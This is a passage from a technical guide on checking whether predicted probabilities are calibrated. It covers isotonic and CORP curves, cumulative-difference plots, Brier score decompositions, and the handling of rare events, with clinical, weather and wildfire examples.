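Chatterjee and Barber's measure multiplies the residuals of neighbouring cases. The MMCE does this for every pair of cases, giving more weight to pairs whose predictions are close. In effect, it compares the joint distribution of predictions and outcomes with one in which the predictions are calibrated. With a suitable kernel, it is related to the distance to calibration, as SmoothECE is. But it gives one number for the whole scale and no μ̂(t) to plot, so a doctor can't use it to see whether the errors are at predictions of 5% or 50%. Błasiok and Nakkiran suspect that this is partly why binned ECE, which readers can see in its diagram, has remained more popular.

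## Curves that need no bin width or bandwidth

Isotonic regression and plots of cumulative differences don't require an analyst to choose a bin width or bandwidth. SmoothECE sets its bandwidth by a rule, but an analyst could reasonably have picked a different rule. Isotonic regression fits the best curve that never decreases, and the data determine the bins. A plot of cumulative differences does no local averaging and shows miscalibration as a slope.

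### Pooling adjacent violators by hand

Sort the cases by prediction and write gᵢ for the height of the curve at case i. Isotonic regression chooses the heights that minimise

Σᵢ (yᵢ − gᵢ)², subject to g₁ ≤ g₂ ≤ … ≤ gₙ.

The pool-adjacent-violators (PAV) algorithm finds the exact solution. It starts with each case as its own block and works upwards from the lowest prediction. When a block has a lower event rate than the block before it, the algorithm merges the two, then compares the merged block with the block before it.

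Here are eight cases, with the curve that results:

| Prediction | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fitted curve | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |

The algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. The outcomes at 0.1 and 0.2 are 0 and 1, which is a rise, so both blocks stand.
2. The outcome at 0.3 is 0, a fall from 1. The algorithm merges 0.2 and 0.3 into a block with a rate of 1/2.
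3. The outcome at 0.4 is 0, which is below 1/2, so this case joins the block and the rate becomes 1/3.
4. The outcomes at 0.5 and 0.6 are both 1, so nothing falls.
5. The outcome at 0.8 is 0. Merging it with 0.6 gives a rate of 1/2, which is below the 1 at 0.5, so that case joins too and the rate becomes 2/3.
6. The outcome at 0.9 is 1, and the algorithm stops.

Each flat stretch of the curve is a bin, and its height is the observed rate in that bin. The analyst does not choose the number of bins or their edges.

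In the running example, if every prediction equals its bin's mean, the observed rate falls only once, from 0.80 to 0.60 between the top two bins. PAV merges those bins and gives both a rate of 0.75. Each prediction keeps its own horizontal position, so the gap at 0.90 is −0.15, half the gap of −0.30 when the bin was separate.

The number of bins is limited because every bin needs a different rate, and a bin of b cases can only have a rate that is a multiple of 1/b. Additional bins therefore have to be larger. Rossellini, Barber and colleagues (2026) proved in *An analysis of binary isotonic regression* that the maximum number of bins for n yes-or-no outcomes is about 0.88 × n^(2/3). Their exact formula gives 4 for eight cases, which the example reaches, and 31 for 200 cases. Real data usually give far fewer bins.

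The curve starts at exactly 0 if the case with the lowest prediction has no event, and ends at exactly 1 if the case with the highest prediction has the event, even when few cases lie behind those values. *A Practical Guide on Graphical Model Validation* (Wüthrich, 2026), written for insurance actuaries, therefore advises merging the lowest few bins, and likewise the highest few, which leaves a small choice about how many to merge.

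### The CORP diagram

Researchers had long used isotonic regression to correct a model's probabilities before Dimitriadis and colleagues made it the basis of a calibration curve, the CORP diagram. CORP stands for consistent, optimally binned, reproducible and PAV-based. The diagram is reproducible because there is nothing to tune, so two analysts with the same data will draw the same curve.

"Optimally binned" means that no other nondecreasing curve has a lower Brier score on these cases. The curve is also best under every other proper score, meaning any score that a forecaster minimises on average by stating the true probability. This optimality is guaranteed only for the cases used to draw the curve. If each block serves as a bin, the corrected predictions have a binned ECE of exactly zero on those cases, but this does not show how well calibrated they are on new ones. For new cases, Rossellini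 and colleagues proved that the ECE of the corrected predictions shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/6), apart from a logarithmic factor, whatever the distribution of the data. This worst-case rate is slow, because halving the bound takes more than 64 times as many cases.

Consistency means that the curve approaches the true calibration function as the sample grows, provided that the function never decreases. A diagram with a fixed number of bins lacks this property because its bins never narrow. The speed depends on the predictions:

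- If they take only a few distinct values, the error shrinks like 1/n^(1/2). The bins settle on those values, and each one then fills up in proportion to the sample.
- If they vary continuously and the true curve rises smoothly, the error shrinks like 1/n^(1/3), because the bins also have to narrow.

Halving the error therefore takes four times as many cases with discrete predictions and eight times as many with continuous ones. Equal-mass bins also achieve the rate for continuous predictions if the number of bins follows the cube-root rule. A kernel smoother's error can shrink faster, like 1/n^(2/5), if the true curve is smooth enough and the bandwidth is right.

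In simulations by Dimitriadis and colleagues, CORP curves had smaller squared errors than binned curves at every sample size, with the largest advantage when predictions were unevenly spread and took many values. Binning did slightly better only when the true curve was nearly flat and there were very few bins. The main simulations used calibrated forecasts, so the true curve was the diagonal, which satisfies isotonic regression's assumption that the curve never falls. They did not include kernel smoothers. The results are good evidence that CORP beats binning when the true curve rises, but they don't show how it performs when the curve falls.

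To draw a consistency band on the diagram, the software simulates outcomes from the original predictions, as Bröcker and Smith did, and reruns PAV on each simulated dataset. For a confidence band, it simulates outcomes from the fitted curve instead. Resampling is slow in large samples, so the software can compute consistency bands there from the known large-sample distributions. In simulations, the 90% bands covered the true curve at about the right rate or slightly too often. The bands are pointwise and assume independent cases.

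### Splitting the Brier score

A CORP diagram also supplies a number for miscalibration, based on an older idea. In 1973 Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts. If nⱼ cases have the prediction fⱼ and an observed rate of ȳⱼ, and ȳ is the base rate, then

Brier score = Σⱼ (nⱼ/n)(ȳⱼ − fⱼ)² − Σⱼ (nⱼ/n)(ȳⱼ − ȳ)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ).

The first term, reliability, is the average squared gap. The second, resolution, grows as the observed rates spread away from the base rate, and it lowers the score. The third, uncertainty, is the score of someone who always announces the base rate. For the running example, again with each prediction at its bin's mean, the split is

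0.00401 − 0.05007 + 0.18750 = 0.14144.

Murphy's split of the Brier score is uninformative for continuous predictions. If every prediction is different, each observed rate is 0 or 1, so reliability equals the entire Brier score and resolution equals uncertainty. Even a useless model would then appear to separate the cases perfectly. Binning the predictions first avoids this, but the three terms no longer combine to give the exact Brier score.

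The CORP version replaces the separate rates with the isotonic curve. Write S for the Brier score of the original predictions, S_C for that of the fitted curve, and S_R for that of the base rate. Then

S = (S − S_C) − (S_R − S_C) + S_R,

and the three terms are miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty. For the eight cases, S is 0.245, S_C is 0.167 and S_R is 0.250, so the split is 0.078 − 0.083 + 0.250. The terms always add up, and any proper score can take the place of the Brier score. With the logarithmic score, n times the miscalibration term is the log-likelihood ratio between the fitted curve and the diagonal, a link that *Universal Inference for Testing Calibration and Specification of Mean Estimates* (2025) uses to build a test of calibration.

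The miscalibration term can't be negative, because the diagonal is itself a curve that never decreases, and the best such curve can't score worse than it. Dimitriadis and colleagues present this as an advantage over earlier splits, some of which gave negative values that are hard to interpret. But for a calibrated model, noise can then only push the term above zero. In the running example the term is 0.0033, and a calibrated model with the same predictions would average about 0.0040. The term therefore needs a simulated baseline, as binned ECE does.

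### What the diagram shows at Niamey

The Niamey rain forecasts, whose binned curve changed so much between 9, 10 and 11 bins, show what the split adds. Dimitriadis and colleagues compared four forecasting methods on the same 92 days: the European centre's raw ensemble of 52 simulations, a statistically corrected version of that ensemble, a reference forecast based on past climate, and a statistical model that used only observed data.

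| Forecast | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.044 |
| Climate reference | 0.234 | 0.022 | 0.032 |
| Corrected ensemble | 0.232 | 0.018 | 0.030 |
| Statistical model | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.056 |

Uncertainty was 0.244 for all four, so the raw ensemble did worse than a constant forecast at the base rate would have. This was because its probabilities were badly off, even though it separated wet days from dry ones better than two of the other forecasts did. When 9 to 20 of the 52 simulations had rain (a probability of 0.17 to 0.38), it rained 12.5% of the time. When 21 to 42 had rain (0.40 to 0.81), it rained 48% of the time. With its probabilities corrected by the isotonic curve, the ensemble would have scored 0.200 and moved into second place, even if the other forecasts were corrected the same way. That score is optimistic, because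 the correction was fitted to the same 92 days it was scored on.

The other three miscalibration terms are too close to rank. A calibrated forecaster who used only the values 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, equally often, would get a miscalibration term of about 0.009 from noise alone over 92 days.

In later work on solar-flare forecasts, Dimitriadis and colleagues found two systems with similar Brier scores, one better calibrated and the other better at discrimination. The Korean Space Weather Agency's forecasts scored 0.184, with a miscalibration of 0.007 and a discrimination of 0.035. A system from Trinity College Dublin scored 0.193, with a miscalibration of 0.034 and a discrimination of 0.052. Although its raw score is worse, the Dublin system is the better starting point for anyone able to recalibrate it.

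### When the true curve falls

It is reasonable to assume that the true curve never decreases. If patients with a predicted risk of 70% had the event less often than those at 60%, the model would be ranking the two groups in the wrong order, and most useful models rank well over most of their range. In raw data, the observed rate nearly always falls somewhere as predicted risk rises, usually because of noise. Dimitriadis and colleagues point out that practitioners routinely dismiss these falls as artefacts. Isotonic regression removes them by a fixed rule.

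The assumption can fail when a model is overconfident about one subgroup. Suppose a model is calibrated for most patients but gives a prediction of 0.9 to many patients from a clinic it has never seen, whose actual risk is 0.4:

| Prediction | Patients | True event rate | Isotonic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,000 from the usual clinics | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 1,000 from the usual clinics | 0.70 | 0.65 |
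| 0.9 | 400 from the usual clinics, 600 from the new one | 0.60 | 0.65 |

At a prediction of 0.9, the true rate is (400 × 0.9 + 600 × 0.4)/1,000, or 0.60, which is lower than at 0.7. If the observed rates match the true ones, PAV merges the top two groups at 0.65. The curve then shows a small error at 0.7, where there is none, and understates the error at 0.9. It also hides the drop in the true rate, the best clue that something is wrong with a subgroup. More data would not help, because the drop is real and PAV cannot fit a decreasing curve.

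Wüthrich gives a similar example with insurance premiums. In his simulated portfolio, premiums up to 1,000 are about 42 too low on average and premiums above 1,000 are 25 too high, so the true curve drops by about 67 at 1,000. The isotonic curve correctly showed that the premiums were miscalibrated, but it ran flat through the middle, where the true curve drops. He still recommends isotonic regression for inspecting calibration. The local regression he tried did not assume a rising curve, but it was hard to tell whether its wiggles were real or noise.

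The assumption that the true curve is nondecreasing matters more for reading the curve than for recalibrating predictions. *Uncertainty quantification for expectation-calibrated predictions* (2026) warns that isotonic regression relies heavily on this assumption, while *Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes isotonic recalibration as free of it. Both are right. In the clinic example, the recalibration works because a corrected prediction of 0.65 is calibrated for the merged group as a whole, but the curve gives the wrong event rates for the separate predictions of 0.7 and 0.9.

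An analyst can check a long flat stretch by splitting it in two and comparing the observed rates. In the clinic example, these would be 0.70 and 0.60 with 1,000 patients each, a fall of almost five standard errors. With 100 patients each, the same fall would be only 1.5 standard errors, too small to distinguish from noise. Confidence bands don't guard against this problem, since even the simultaneous bands of Dimitriadis and colleagues assume that the true event rate never falls as the predicted probability rises.

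### Plotting cumulative differences

Tygert (2021), in *Cumulative deviation of a subpopulation from the full population*, and then Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues recommended a plot that makes no assumption about the shape of the curve. The analyst sorts the cases by prediction and keeps a running total of outcome minus prediction, divided by the number of cases:

Cₖ = (1/n) Σⱼ₌₁ᵏ (yⱼ − fⱼ).

For the eight cases used earlier, this gives:

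| Prediction | Outcome | Difference | Running total | Cₖ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.0125 |
| 0.2 | 1 | +0.8 | 0.7 | 0.0875 |
| 0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | 0.4 | 0.0500 |
| 0.4 | 0 | −0.4 | 0.0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0625 |
| 0.6 | 1 | +0.4 | 0.9 | 0.1125 |
| 0.8 | 0 | −0.8 | 0.1 | 0.0125 |
| 0.9 | 1 | +0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0250 |

The plot shows Cₖ against k/n, the share of cases covered so far. Between any two points, the line rises by the sum of the differences divided by n and runs horizontally by the number of cases divided by n. The slope is therefore the average of y − f for those cases, which is their gap. A calibrated model gives a roughly flat line. Whatever the line's height, a rising stretch means that the model underestimates the risk there, and a falling stretch means that it overestimates it.

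In the running example, the line falls by 0.010 over the first half of the plot, a slope of −0.02. Over the last five cases it falls by 0.0075 across a horizontal distance of 0.025, a slope of −0.30. That last gap is the most prominent feature of a binned diagram, but here it is a steep, very short drop, so readers can see how few cases it is based on.

### The largest deviation and the range

Two statistics summarise the plot:

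- the largest deviation is the maximum of |Cₖ|;
- the range is the highest value of Cₖ minus the lowest, counting the starting point C₀ = 0.

They are versions of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov and Kuiper statistics, which statisticians use to compare distributions. The range equals the largest total error, in either direction, over any run of consecutive cases. Tygert slightly prefers the range because it doesn't depend on where on the scale the sum starts.

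If the model is calibrated, the line is a random walk that ends, on average, at zero. The standard deviation of its end point is

σ = (1/n) √(Σⱼ fⱼ(1 − fⱼ)).

For a calibrated model in a large sample, the largest deviation averages about 1.25σ and the range about 1.60σ. The largest deviation exceeds 2.24σ for only 5% of calibrated models, and the range exceeds 2.50σ for only 5%. For the eight cases, σ is 1.2/8 = 0.15, the largest deviation is 0.1125, or 0.75σ, and the range is 0.125, or 0.83σ. Eight cases are too few for the large-sample values to be accurate, but neither result suggests miscalibration.

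Since σ is at most 1/(2√n), the range for a calibrated model averages at most about 0.8/√n. This bound halves whenever the sample quadruples, and the analyst doesn't have to decide how fast bins should narrow. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues also value having no settings to choose because analysts who must satisfy a regulator can't improve their results by moving bin edges.

The statistics miss errors that alternate in sign. For example, a model might make 1,000 evenly spread predictions that are 0.10 too low in the first band of width 0.1, 0.10 too high in the second, and so on through ten bands. The true ECE is 0.10, but apart from noise the line repeatedly rises by 0.01 and falls back, so the range is 0.01, less than one σ. Tygert acknowledges this limitation. A severe error confined to a few cases also hardly changes either statistic, even when the drop is clearly visible on the plot.

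### Judging slopes

Tygert's largest example covers 1,281,167 ImageNet images, classified by the neural network ResNet-18. The range was a modest 0.033, but this was 112σ because the dataset is so large. The line flattened at a confidence of about 0.97, so the third of images above that level were well calibrated. This change was hard to see in diagrams with 100 or 1,000 bins. The network was trained on these same images, so the example illustrates the plot but doesn't show how well the network would do on new ones.

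The drawback of cumulative plots is that readers have to judge slopes. A doctor who wants to know what happens to patients with a predicted risk of 20% can read the answer off an ordinary calibration curve. On a cumulative plot, the doctor has to find 20% on an unevenly spaced axis, choose a stretch of line around it and divide its rise by its length. Dimitriadis and colleagues object that cumulative quantities are unintuitive for this reason.

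Choosing a stretch also brings back the choice of width that the method was meant to avoid. The slope over a stretch of m cases is as noisy as the observed rate in a bin of m cases. Random walks often seem to drift for short spells, and Tygert warns readers not to mistake this drift for minor deviations. He draws a triangle of height 2σ at the start of the line to show the scale of the noise, and he trusts long, steep stretches most. The two summary statistics don't require this judgement.

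### Which method to use

An analyst can combine the methods, for example by testing calibration with the range, then plotting an isotonic curve with a few binned points to show any decrease that the isotonic fit has flattened.

| Method | Serves best when | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Bins | predictions take few values, or users see only categories | moving an edge can create or hide a gap |
| Kernel smoothing | the curve may bend or fall, and many cases lie near the probabilities of interest | the bandwidth can flatten real errors or follow noise |
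| Isotonic regression | higher predictions very probably mean higher risk, and others must be able to reproduce the curve | flat stretches can hide a real fall, and the ends rest on few cases |
| Cumulative differences | the aim is an overall test, or finding where miscalibration begins in a large dataset | alternating errors cancel, and readers may see slopes in noise |

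## Rare events: when a calibrated model looks wrong and a wrong model looks calibrated

Suppose a calibrated model gives 1,000 patients the same risk, 0.001, and an analyst puts them all in one bin. On average, one of them will have the event. The actual number varies by chance:

| Events in the bin | Observed rate | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 37% |
| 1 | 0.001 | 37% |
| 2 | 0.002 | 18% |
| 3 or more | 0.003 or more | 8% |

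Suppose a perfectly calibrated model predicts a probability of 0.1% for each of the 1,000 cases in a bin, so that one event is expected. The observed rate will equal the prediction only 37% of the time. It will be zero another 37% of the time, and at least double the prediction the remaining 26%. The model will therefore look badly wrong in most samples, even though 1,000 cases are enough to estimate the rate of a common event very precisely.

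### Precision depends on events

The standard error of an observed rate is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a rare event, the useful question is how large this is compared with p itself. Dividing by p gives the relative standard error,

√((1 − p)/(np)) ≈ 1/√(np).

The approximation holds when p is small. The number of cases then matters only through np, the expected number of events.

| Expected events | Relative standard error | Cases at a risk of 0.01 | Cases at a risk of 0.001 |
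|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 32% | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 25 | 20% | 2,500 | 25,000 |
| 100 | 10% | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 400 | 5% | 40,000 | 400,000 |

Estimating an event rate with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 100 events, or 100,000 cases at a risk of 0.001. A 95% margin of ±10% in relative terms takes about 384 events.

The COVID-19 study that Riley and colleagues planned needed 182 events among 423 patients (an event rate of 43%) to estimate the ratio of observed to predicted events with an interval 0.22 wide. At an event rate of 0.1%, the same precision requires about 317 events among 317,000 patients, which is about 750 times as many patients but less than twice as many events.

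These figures assume that the events are independent.

### Bins with no events

An observed rate of zero doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. A reasonable upper limit is the rate at which a bin would still have no events 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives p ≈ 3/n, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p. This is the rule of three, which sets the 95% upper limit on the event rate at about 3/n after n cases without an event. For the bin of 1,000 patients, the limit is 0.003, so the true rate may equal the predicted 0.001, be far lower, or be nearly three times as high.

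The rule also helps analysts plan sample sizes. To show that a risk is below 0.001, they need about 3,000 cases with no events. Even if the true risk is 0.0005, the chance of seeing no events in that many cases is only 22%. A single event among n cases raises the upper limit to about 4.7/n.

The analyst should keep a bin without events on the plot and draw it as a bar from 0 to 3/n, where n is the number of cases in the bin. Leaving such bins out biases the curve upward, as does requiring a minimum number of observed events. For example, if a calibrated model predicts 0.001 for every case, bins of 1,000 cases average one event each, but those with at least one event average 1.58.

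### Why a minimum number of cases gives false comfort

A common minimum of 30 cases per bin is too small when the predicted risk is 0.001. Even if that prediction is correct, a bin of 30 cases has no events 97% of the time. Otherwise, the observed rate is at least 0.033, or 33 times the prediction.

The earlier formula for absolute precision doesn't help either. For a risk of 0.001 and a margin of ±0.05, it requires only two cases. That is correct, but the margin is 50 times the risk itself. For a margin of ±r as a share of the risk, the formula becomes

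n ≥ ((1 − p)/p) × (1.96/r)².

When the event rate is 1 in 1,000, even a loose margin of ±50% requires about 15,000 cases, or 15 events. For rare events, the analyst should set the minimum bin count in expected events, calculated as the sum of the predicted probabilities in the bin.

Equal-mass bins, which usually protect against sparse points, fail here too. Suppose 10,000 cases include ten events, and the analyst forms ten bins of 1,000 cases. If the model ranks cases well, six of the events might fall in the top bin. The other four can occupy at most four of the remaining nine bins, so at least five bins have no events. The analyst can instead cut the sorted list so that the predictions in each bin add up to the same total. Each point then has about the same relative error, though the lowest bin may contain most of the dataset.

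### Small gaps that hide large errors

Suppose a model predicts a risk of 0.001 for every patient when the true risk is 0.003. Among 100,000 patients, it predicts 100 events and about 300 occur. The model understates the risk threefold, but its true ECE is the absolute gap, which is only 0.002. That looks excellent next to the median true ECE of 0.012 that Berta and colleagues found across their 176 classifiers.

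A model that gives every patient a risk of zero would have an ECE of 0.003 in this population, equal to the base rate. An analyst who reports ECE for a rare event should therefore report the base rate too. Here the ECE is two-thirds of the base rate, which is clearly poor.

The Brier score also barely reflects the error. It is 0.002995 for the model that predicts 0.001 and 0.002991 for one that correctly predicts 0.003, a difference of about 0.1%. The logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the observed outcome, differs by about 6%. The difference is larger because, when the event occurs, halving its predicted probability adds the same penalty however small that probability was.

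A calibration curve may not reveal the error either. For 1,000 cases with a predicted probability of 0.001, the 95% consistency bar runs from 0 to 0.003. If the true event rate is 0.003, the observed rate will still fall inside that bar about 65% of the time. With 5,000 cases the bar is narrower, and the observed rate will fall inside it only about 12% of the time.

Yu, Sariaslan and colleagues (2026), in *Redevelopment and validation of clinical risk assessment models for suicide*, built a model of 12-month suicide risk for people with schizophrenia-spectrum disorders in Sweden and tested it on 52,117 patients in Finland, 0.7% of whom died by suicide. The ICI, the average distance between the smoothed curve and the diagonal, was only 0.0013. But the calibration intercept was −0.165. For a rare event, the intercept is close to the logarithm of observed over predicted events, so about 15%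 fewer patients died by suicide than the model predicted.

The average error of 0.0013 is nearly a fifth of a 0.7% risk. Yu and colleagues warn that absolute errors are inherently small when incidence is below 1%. The maximum distance, Emax, was 0.052, forty times the average, but it describes the worst point on the curve and is a poor guide to the error for a typical patient. Neither figure reveals the general overestimate. The intercept revealed it (p = 0.0015), and Yu and colleagues corrected it. The p-value does not show whether an overestimate of 15% matters to a doctor, and the same was true of the Hosmer–Lemeshow test in large samples.

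### Observed-to-expected ratios

The simplest relative measure divides the number of events by the number the model predicts:

O/E = Σyᵢ / Σfᵢ.

A ratio of 1 means that the totals agree, a ratio below 1 means that the model overestimates the risk, and a ratio above 1 means that it underestimates it. For rare, independent events, an approximate 95% interval is

O/E × exp(±1.96/√O),

where O is the observed number of events. The model that predicted 100 events when 300 occurred has a ratio of 3.0, with an interval from 2.7 to 3.4.

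The Finnish results show how well 1/√O works. For schizophrenia-spectrum disorders, there were about 365 suicides, so the formula gives a standard error of 0.052 for the logarithm of the ratio. Yu and colleagues report 0.0517 for the intercept. They also tested a separate model on 30,444 patients with bipolar disorder, about 152 of whom died by suicide. The formula gives 0.081, and the reported standard error is 0.0812. The intercept for that model was 0.055, which is no evidence of systematic miscalibration, but its confidence interval includes anything from 10% fewer deaths than predicted to 24% more.

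Readers should check whether a reported ratio is observed over expected events or the inverse. Studies of clinical prediction models normally report observed over expected. *Bridging assessment and treatment for repeat suicidality in prisons* defines its ratio that way and gives a value of 1.09, with an interval from 0.88 to 1.35, for 78 observed and 84.8 predicted events. But 78/84.8 is 0.92, so the published figure is actually expected over observed. Anyone who relied on the stated definition would conclude that the model slightly underestimated the risk, when it slightly overestimated it.

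Weather researchers divide the number of predicted events by the number observed and call the result the frequency bias. *A Free Knob* (Munim, Saiem and colleagues, 2026) studied radar forecasts at an intensity that only 0.081% of pixels reach. With pixels grouped into blocks, one model had a frequency bias of 0.172, so it predicted about one block at that intensity for every six that occurred. These were yes-or-no forecasts, and the ratio measures whether the model forecasts intense rain often enough, without testing any probabilities.

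An overall O/E ratio near 1 shows only mean calibration, because opposite errors can cancel. The heavy-rain forecasts in *Radar Maxima* (2025) were too high wherever the forecast probability exceeded 5%, but the many forecasts with very small probabilities were too low, so the errors offset each other in the overall figures. A single O/E for all the forecasts would have hidden both errors, so the analyst should also compute the ratio within ranges of the predicted probability.

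### A suicide-risk model in Oxford

Studies of models for rare outcomes often don't report calibration. The review *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* found that 28 of 29 tests of such models on new patients reported how well the model ranked people by risk, but only nine reported any measure of calibration.

Lagerberg, Yukhnenko and colleagues (2026), in *External validation, recalibration and updating of the OxSATS risk model for suicide*, reported both. OxSATS, a model built from Swedish registers, estimates a person's risk of suicide in the 12 months after they go to hospital for self-harm. Lagerberg and colleagues applied it to 16,130 people who came to a large hospital in Oxford between 2000 and 2018, of whom 106 died by suicide within the year.

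The model ranked people fairly well, with a c-index (a version of the AUC that allows for the timing of events) of 0.73. But O/E was 0.57 (interval 0.47 to 0.69), which implies that the model predicted about 186 deaths. The average predicted risk was therefore about 1.15%, against an observed 0.66%. A gap of half a percentage point would be almost invisible on an ordinary calibration plot, but a service using these predictions to decide how many people to follow up would plan for 75% more deaths than occur.

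The interval was about as narrow as 106 deaths allow. In their power analysis, Lagerberg and colleagues had expected about 97 deaths to give an interval from 0.80 to 1.20 around a ratio of 1, which is consistent with 1.96/√97 ≈ 0.20. The 106 deaths are enough to detect the overestimate and meet the usual 100-event rule for validation studies, but they are much less adequate for a calibration curve. The 20 equal-mass bins they plotted hold about 800 people each but only about five deaths on average, so the observed death rate in a typical bin has a relative standard error of about 43%.

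That average is optimistic for most bins. If the predictions were normally distributed on the log-odds scale, a c-index of 0.73 would imply that about 23 of the 106 deaths fell in the top bin and only about 20 in the bottom ten bins combined. The relative standard error would then be about 21% for the top point and about 70% for a typical point in the lower half.

The ratio is also uncertain because the Oxford records lacked one of the model's predictors, whether a person currently took psychotropic medication. Lagerberg and colleagues gave everyone the Swedish average of 0.557 for this predictor. When they instead assigned each person a random yes or no, 1,000 times, the mean ratio was 0.52, with an interval from 0.52 to 0.53. That narrow interval describes only the average of the simulations and doesn't include the uncertainty from having 106 deaths.

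The definition of the event also affects O/E. Counting deaths of undetermined intent as suicides raised the 12-month rate from 0.5% to 0.7%. An increase of 0.2 percentage points would barely change O/E for a common outcome, but here it raises O/E roughly in proportion to the increase in deaths. O/E ranged from 0.41 to 0.56 across the study's alternative definitions of the outcome and of the first self-harm episode to count.

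Lagerberg and colleagues then recalibrated the model, which brought O/E to 1.00 (interval 0.77 to 1.25). This was expected because they recalibrated it on these same patients.

### Logarithmic bins and axes

Equal-width bins suit rare events badly because nearly all the predictions fall in the first one. Logarithmic bins cover equal ratios of probability instead. Here is an invented example with 80,000 cases, in which each bin's upper edge is ten times its lower edge:

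| Bin | Cases | Mean prediction | Expected events | Observed events | O/E (95% interval) | Absolute gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001–0.001 | 60,000 | 0.0005 | 30 | 90 | 3.00 (2.4–3.7) | 0.0010 |
| 0.001–0.01 | 15,000 | 0.004 | 60 | 66 | 1.10 (0.9–1.4) | 0.0004 |
| 0.01–0.1 | 4,000 | 0.03 | 120 | 108 | 0.90 (0.7–1.1) | 0.0030 |
| 0.1–1 | 1,000 | 0.2 | 200 | 190 | 0.95 (0.8–1.1) | 0.0100 |

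The model understates the risk threefold for three-quarters of the cases. The largest absolute gap, however, is in the top bin, where the ratio is close to 1 and the difference could easily be noise. The binned ECE is 88/80,000, or 0.0011. With ten equal-width bins, the first three rows would all fall in the bin from 0 to 0.1. That bin would have a mean prediction of 0.0027 and an observed rate of 0.0033, so its point would lie almost on the diagonal.

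Narrower equal-width bins don't necessarily solve the problem. Pathak and colleagues began with 101 bins spaced 0.01 apart, but every forecast below 0.005 still falls in the lowest bin, so forecasts of 0.0001 and 0.004 contribute to the same point.

The plot needs logarithmic axes as well. On a linear axis, the first two rows of the table lie within 0.5% of the plot's width. On logarithmic axes, equal distances represent equal ratios, so a threefold error looks the same size at 0.0005 as at 0.05. The diagonal still represents perfect calibration, and a model that is wrong by a constant factor gives a line parallel to it. A logarithmic axis cannot show zero, so the analyst can mark a bin without events with an arrow pointing down from its upper limit of 3/n.

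Another solution is to change the units. USGS's wildfire forecast diagram, *Predicted Probability (per million) based on WFPI and historic averages* (2017), counts large fires per million, with a historic average of about one. According to the accompanying text, the observed risk was about seven times greater when the predicted risk was extreme than when it was moderate. This ratio shows that the forecasts separate dangerous conditions from ordinary ones, but judging calibration also requires comparing the observed and predicted rates in each class.

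Kernel smoothing on the probability scale has the same weakness as equal-width bins. Suppose every prediction in the table equals its bin's mean, and the analyst uses a Gaussian kernel with a bandwidth of 0.05. At a prediction of 0.0005, a case at 0.004 gets a weight of 0.998 and a case at 0.03 gets a weight of 0.84. The curve's height at 0.0005 is 0.0031, about double the observed rate of 0.0015. At a prediction of 0.004, eight times higher, the curve's height is 0.0032. The curve is nearly flat across the region of interest, and a calibrated model's curve would be too.

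Smoothing on the log-odds scale keeps these groups apart. With a bandwidth of 0.5 on that scale, a case at 0.004 gets a weight of only about 0.0002 when the analyst estimates the rate at 0.0005. The analyst still has to convert the effective count into expected events, because an effective count of 10,000 at a risk of 0.0005 amounts to only five.

### Enriched test sets

Checking 100,000 outcomes to find 100 events is expensive, so researchers often keep every event and only a sample of the non-events. Such an enriched sample changes the event rate at every prediction. If the sample keeps a share s of the non-events, a true event rate p becomes

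r = p / (p + s(1 − p)).

Keeping only 1% of the non-events turns a true rate of 0.001 into 0.001/0.01099, or about 0.091. A rate of 0.01 becomes 0.50, and a rate of 0.1 becomes 0.92. A perfectly calibrated model would then appear to greatly underestimate the risk.

Enrichment divides the odds of a non-event by 1/s, so it multiplies the odds of the event by 1/s. The correction multiplies them by s again:

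p = sr / (sr + 1 − r).

This converts the observed rate of 0.091 to 0.001. The analyst can correct the observed rates this way or give each retained non-event a weight of 1/s. If the share retained varies by group, each non-event needs the weight for its own group.

Reweighting appears to greatly reduce precision. Suppose there are 100,000 cases at a risk of 0.001, and the researcher keeps all 100 events but only 999 of the 99,900 non-events, giving each retained non-event a weight of 100. The weights add up to 100,000, but the effective count is about 1,000. At a risk of 0.001, that count would imply a relative error of 100%.

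That figure is far too pessimistic, because the effective count assumes that the weights have nothing to do with the outcomes. Here only non-events have large weights. The relative standard error of the corrected rate is really about

√(1/events + 1/retained non-events) = √(1/100 + 1/999) ≈ 10.5%,

compared with 10% for the full 100,000 cases. Discarding 99% of the non-events costs almost nothing, because the events supply nearly all the information. The cost becomes noticeable when the retained non-events are about as few as the events. With 100 of each, the error is about 14%.

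Enrichment causes the opposite problem when researchers use it for training. The model learns the event rate of the enriched data and overestimates the risk in ordinary data. Phelps, Woolford and Lizotte (2024) describe this for wildfires, which occur in less than 0.1% of the cells in a fine grid of places and times.

Vahid Yousefnia, Bölle and Gerz (2023) found in *A machine-learning approach to thunderstorm forecasting through post-processing of simulation data* that the correction can work well. When they trained their neural network on data with the natural share of thunderstorms, it predicted "no thunderstorm" every time. They therefore trained it on equal numbers of cases with and without a thunderstorm, and tested it on 100,000 cases with a base rate of 2.1%. To correct the outputs, they multiplied the odds by 0.021/0.979, which changed an output of 0.5 to 0.021 and one of 0.9 to 0.16.

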